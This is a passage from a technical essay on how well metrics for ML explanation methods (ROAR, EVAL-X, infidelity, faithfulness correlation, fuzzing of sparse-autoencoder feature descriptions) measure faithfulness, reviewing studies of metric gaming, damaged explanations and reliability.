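The new scores are accurate in the sense that the combined system does lose confidence when those words disappear. But it does so only on inputs that testers create, so the scores don't measure how it classifies real reviews. Testers would expose most of the increase if they compared all explanations on a model that the explanations' developers can't modify and gave a random explanation the same treatment. This trick would not work against ROAR, because the tester trains the new networks.

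Hsia and colleagues also obtained high scores on EVAL-X, the classifier trained on random masks to expose explanations that encode the answer. They took only the predicted label from the model and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with ten such words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the model on whole reviews. They had set a drop of more than 10% as the sign of encoding, so neither explanation counted as encoded. The highlighted words may well have been good evidence about the reviews, but the researchers chose them without examining how the model reached its answer. A high EVAL-X score therefore can't show which words the model used.

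They argue that people are supposed to optimise a benchmark, so this isn't merely cheating. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, required real advances in computer vision. By that standard, a metric for explanations is useful only if the easiest way to get a high score is to produce better explanations.

### Damaging explanations on purpose

If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn this idea into a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. Suppose a model's average estimate for a house is €300,000, and an explanation attributes +€20,000 to a floor area of 150 square metres and −€5,000 to an age of 40 years. The reconstructed prediction for such a house is €315,000. To predict new cases, they average the attribution scores of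 cases with similar values of a feature, which gives a curve of effect against value for each feature. They then read the new case's effect off each curve and add up the effects. Unlike the student test, this test uses no second model whose own ability could affect the result.

Selbæk and Hammer measured how well the rebuilt predictions match the model's with $R^2$, which is 1 if the two are equal and 0 if the rebuilt predictions do no better than always giving the average. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. They then shuffled the values along each curve, which assigned the same effects to the wrong feature values. The scores fell to −0.416 for SHAP and −0.218 for LIME.

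Part of a good score can still be achieved without any explanation. In a control, the curves came from the model's own predictions, averaged over cases with similar values of a feature. With a fitted weight for each curve, this control reached 0.781 and SHAP reached 0.823, so the attribution scores added only 0.042.

Selbæk and Hammer also used damaged explanations to test five established metrics beside their own. Besides infidelity, the squared error when the scores predict the effect of random changes, these were:

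- faithfulness correlation, which compares the total score of random groups of features with the change in output when average values replace them
- max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly
- complexity and sparseness, which measure how far the credit is concentrated on a few features

The table gives the share of cases in which each metric scored the intact explanation better than the damaged one. Guessing would give 0.5. The noise is relative to how much each curve varies.

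| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

The damaged explanation usually scored better on complexity and sparseness. Noise inflates the attribution scores of a few features by chance, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often list them next to metrics that are, and readers may take a better score on any of them as a sign of a better explanation.

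Infidelity detected noise but gave the shuffled explanation the better score in about two-thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mainly tests the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. For example, suppose the model is $f(x)=x$ and there are two cases, $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Measured from the average of 0, the feature contributes −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Infidelity multiplies each score by a small change $I$ and compares the result with the change in the output, which is $I$ in both cases. The squared errors are $4I^2$ and 0. Swapping the scores also swaps the errors, so the average stays the same and the metric can't detect the swap. Infidelity treats scores as slopes, so part of the failure may come from applying it to contributions, although this doesn't explain why the shuffled version did better.

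The good results also depend on the kind of damage. Turning every curve upside down would reverse the meaning of an explanation but leave max-sensitivity unchanged, since the explanation would still vary by the same amount. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge another limitation in that they computed several of the metrics from the same curves they had damaged. They did not include ROAR. Hooker and colleagues' artificial trial was a similar check with one large step of damage, and ROAR correctly gave the reversed ranking a bad score. A series of smaller steps would show how fine a difference ROAR can detect.

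### Do repeated measurements agree?

A metric that measures the right thing on average is still a poor guide if its results vary too much. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this variation with a method from psychological testing. They ranked the attribution methods by a deletion score on each of 10,000 test images and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. On their scale, 1 means that every image gives the same order and 0 means that agreement is no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real attribution methods.

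The order of the methods also depended on the test procedure. Gradient times input came first when deleted pixels were filled with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they were filled with random colours. The order reversed when Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, so that a slow fall in confidence counted as good. An edge detector that doesn't use the network then did better than SHAP and gradient times input. An edge detector ranks areas of uniform colour last, and deleting those areas removes little information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites another study in which the order of six attribution methods changed with the fill value.

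An attribution method may really work better on some images than on others, so disagreement between images doesn't necessarily mean that the metric is at fault. An average over 10,000 images can also be precise when the images disagree, though it is then a poor guide to the next image. Tomsett and colleagues examined only one CIFAR-10 network, and they left out ROAR because it can't score a single map and needs too much computation. Metrics can also disagree because they test different claims about the model, as Shanklin and colleagues argue. A tester could defend a fill value or order of removal by explaining which claim it tests, but Tomsett and colleagues found that researchers mostly gave no reason for their choice of fill.

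Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested ten metrics against two requirements. After a change to the image or the network too small to alter the predicted class, the scores and the order of the attribution methods should stay the same. After a change large enough to alter the prediction, the scores should get worse. No metric met both requirements perfectly, and on ImageNet faithfulness correlation had the lowest overall result. After tiny changes, only about a third of the attribution methods kept their rank. That comparison included three methods, so a random order would also have kept a third in place on average.

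The same metric had the best record at detecting Selbæk and Hammer's damaged explanations. One study used photographs and the other used tables, but the tasks also differed in difficulty. Detecting a damaged explanation is easier than ranking three working methods consistently. Papers that introduce a new attribution method usually need to rank working methods.

A stable metric isn't necessarily accurate either. In the ImageNet tests, the complexity metric ranked the methods in exactly the same order after every tiny change, yet it was one of the metrics that gave damaged explanations better scores. Hedström and colleagues warn against treating reliability as validity. They recommend using several kinds of metric and checking each one on the data and model being studied.

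### Scoring descriptions without reading them

Explanations in words raise a similar problem. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often have one language model describe each feature and another test the description. In a test called fuzzing, the second model reads short texts with marked words and judges whether those words fit the description. The feature was active in only some of the texts.

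Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the number of marks in a text usually showed whether it was active or inactive. In 1,001 stored test runs on GPT-2 features, the inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and the active ones 1.9. Within each run, every inactive text had the same number of marks. A rule that was given this number and only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models, which could read the description, were right 83.8% of the time. The runs had not stored the positions of the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the public code. A version of the rule without that number was right 90.2% of the time on 500 new features, against 84.4% for the language models.

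As with mask leakage, the existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that a model used it. Chen redrew the marks so that they followed the same pattern in both kinds of text. The counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of the Llama model that had done part of the original scoring changed by only 0.001. A related test, in which a model predicts how active a feature is on each word, showed more sign of a problem. A small model trained without any descriptions scored 83% as high as the same model trained with them.

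Shuffling the descriptions is a direct control. On texts cut from web pages at random positions, one scorer's predictions correlated with the feature's real activity at 0.331 when it was given the correct description and at 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one, so those scores clearly depended on the description. Chen also recommends publishing the best score a rule can reach without the description. For ROAR, the corresponding figures would be the scores of random blocks and of an edge filter.

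Chen doesn't conclude that published comparisons between features are wrong, but the experiment that looked for such errors was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a shortcut in the data for half of the features, the experiment flagged a problem in none of the 200 trials.

### Do the failures need unusual explanations?

Defenders of these metrics can reply that nobody uses shuffled explanations or classifiers with a built-in detector for test inputs. A metric can work well in normal use and still fail when somebody tampers with it. This is a good answer to the film-review experiment as long as the tester controls the model. It also fits the Llama result, since that scorer did not depend on the shortcut in its test.

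The reply is much weaker for ROAR's sensitivity to smoothness. Song and colleagues measured the smoothness of ordinary, unblurred maps using total variation, which is high when neighbouring pixels in a mask often differ. A linear fit on total variation accounted for 82 to 95% of the differences in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal, and smoother maps scored better. The correlation alone doesn't show that smoothness caused the better scores, because a map that correctly marks a whole object will also be smooth. But the blurring experiments changed smoothness directly and had the same effect. This evidence comes from images and doesn't count against ROAR on tabular data, where columns have no neighbours to blur.

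This matters even when nobody intends to mislead. Many attribution methods include a smoothing step, and a developer who tries several filter widths and keeps the one with the best ROAR score has optimised the map for the test. The reliability studies also used standard methods and normal settings. A simple precaution when comparing two methods is to blur both methods' maps by several amounts and run ROAR again. If the methods swap ranks, or if blurring changes their scores by more than the gap between them, the original gap is weak evidence that one method describes the model better.
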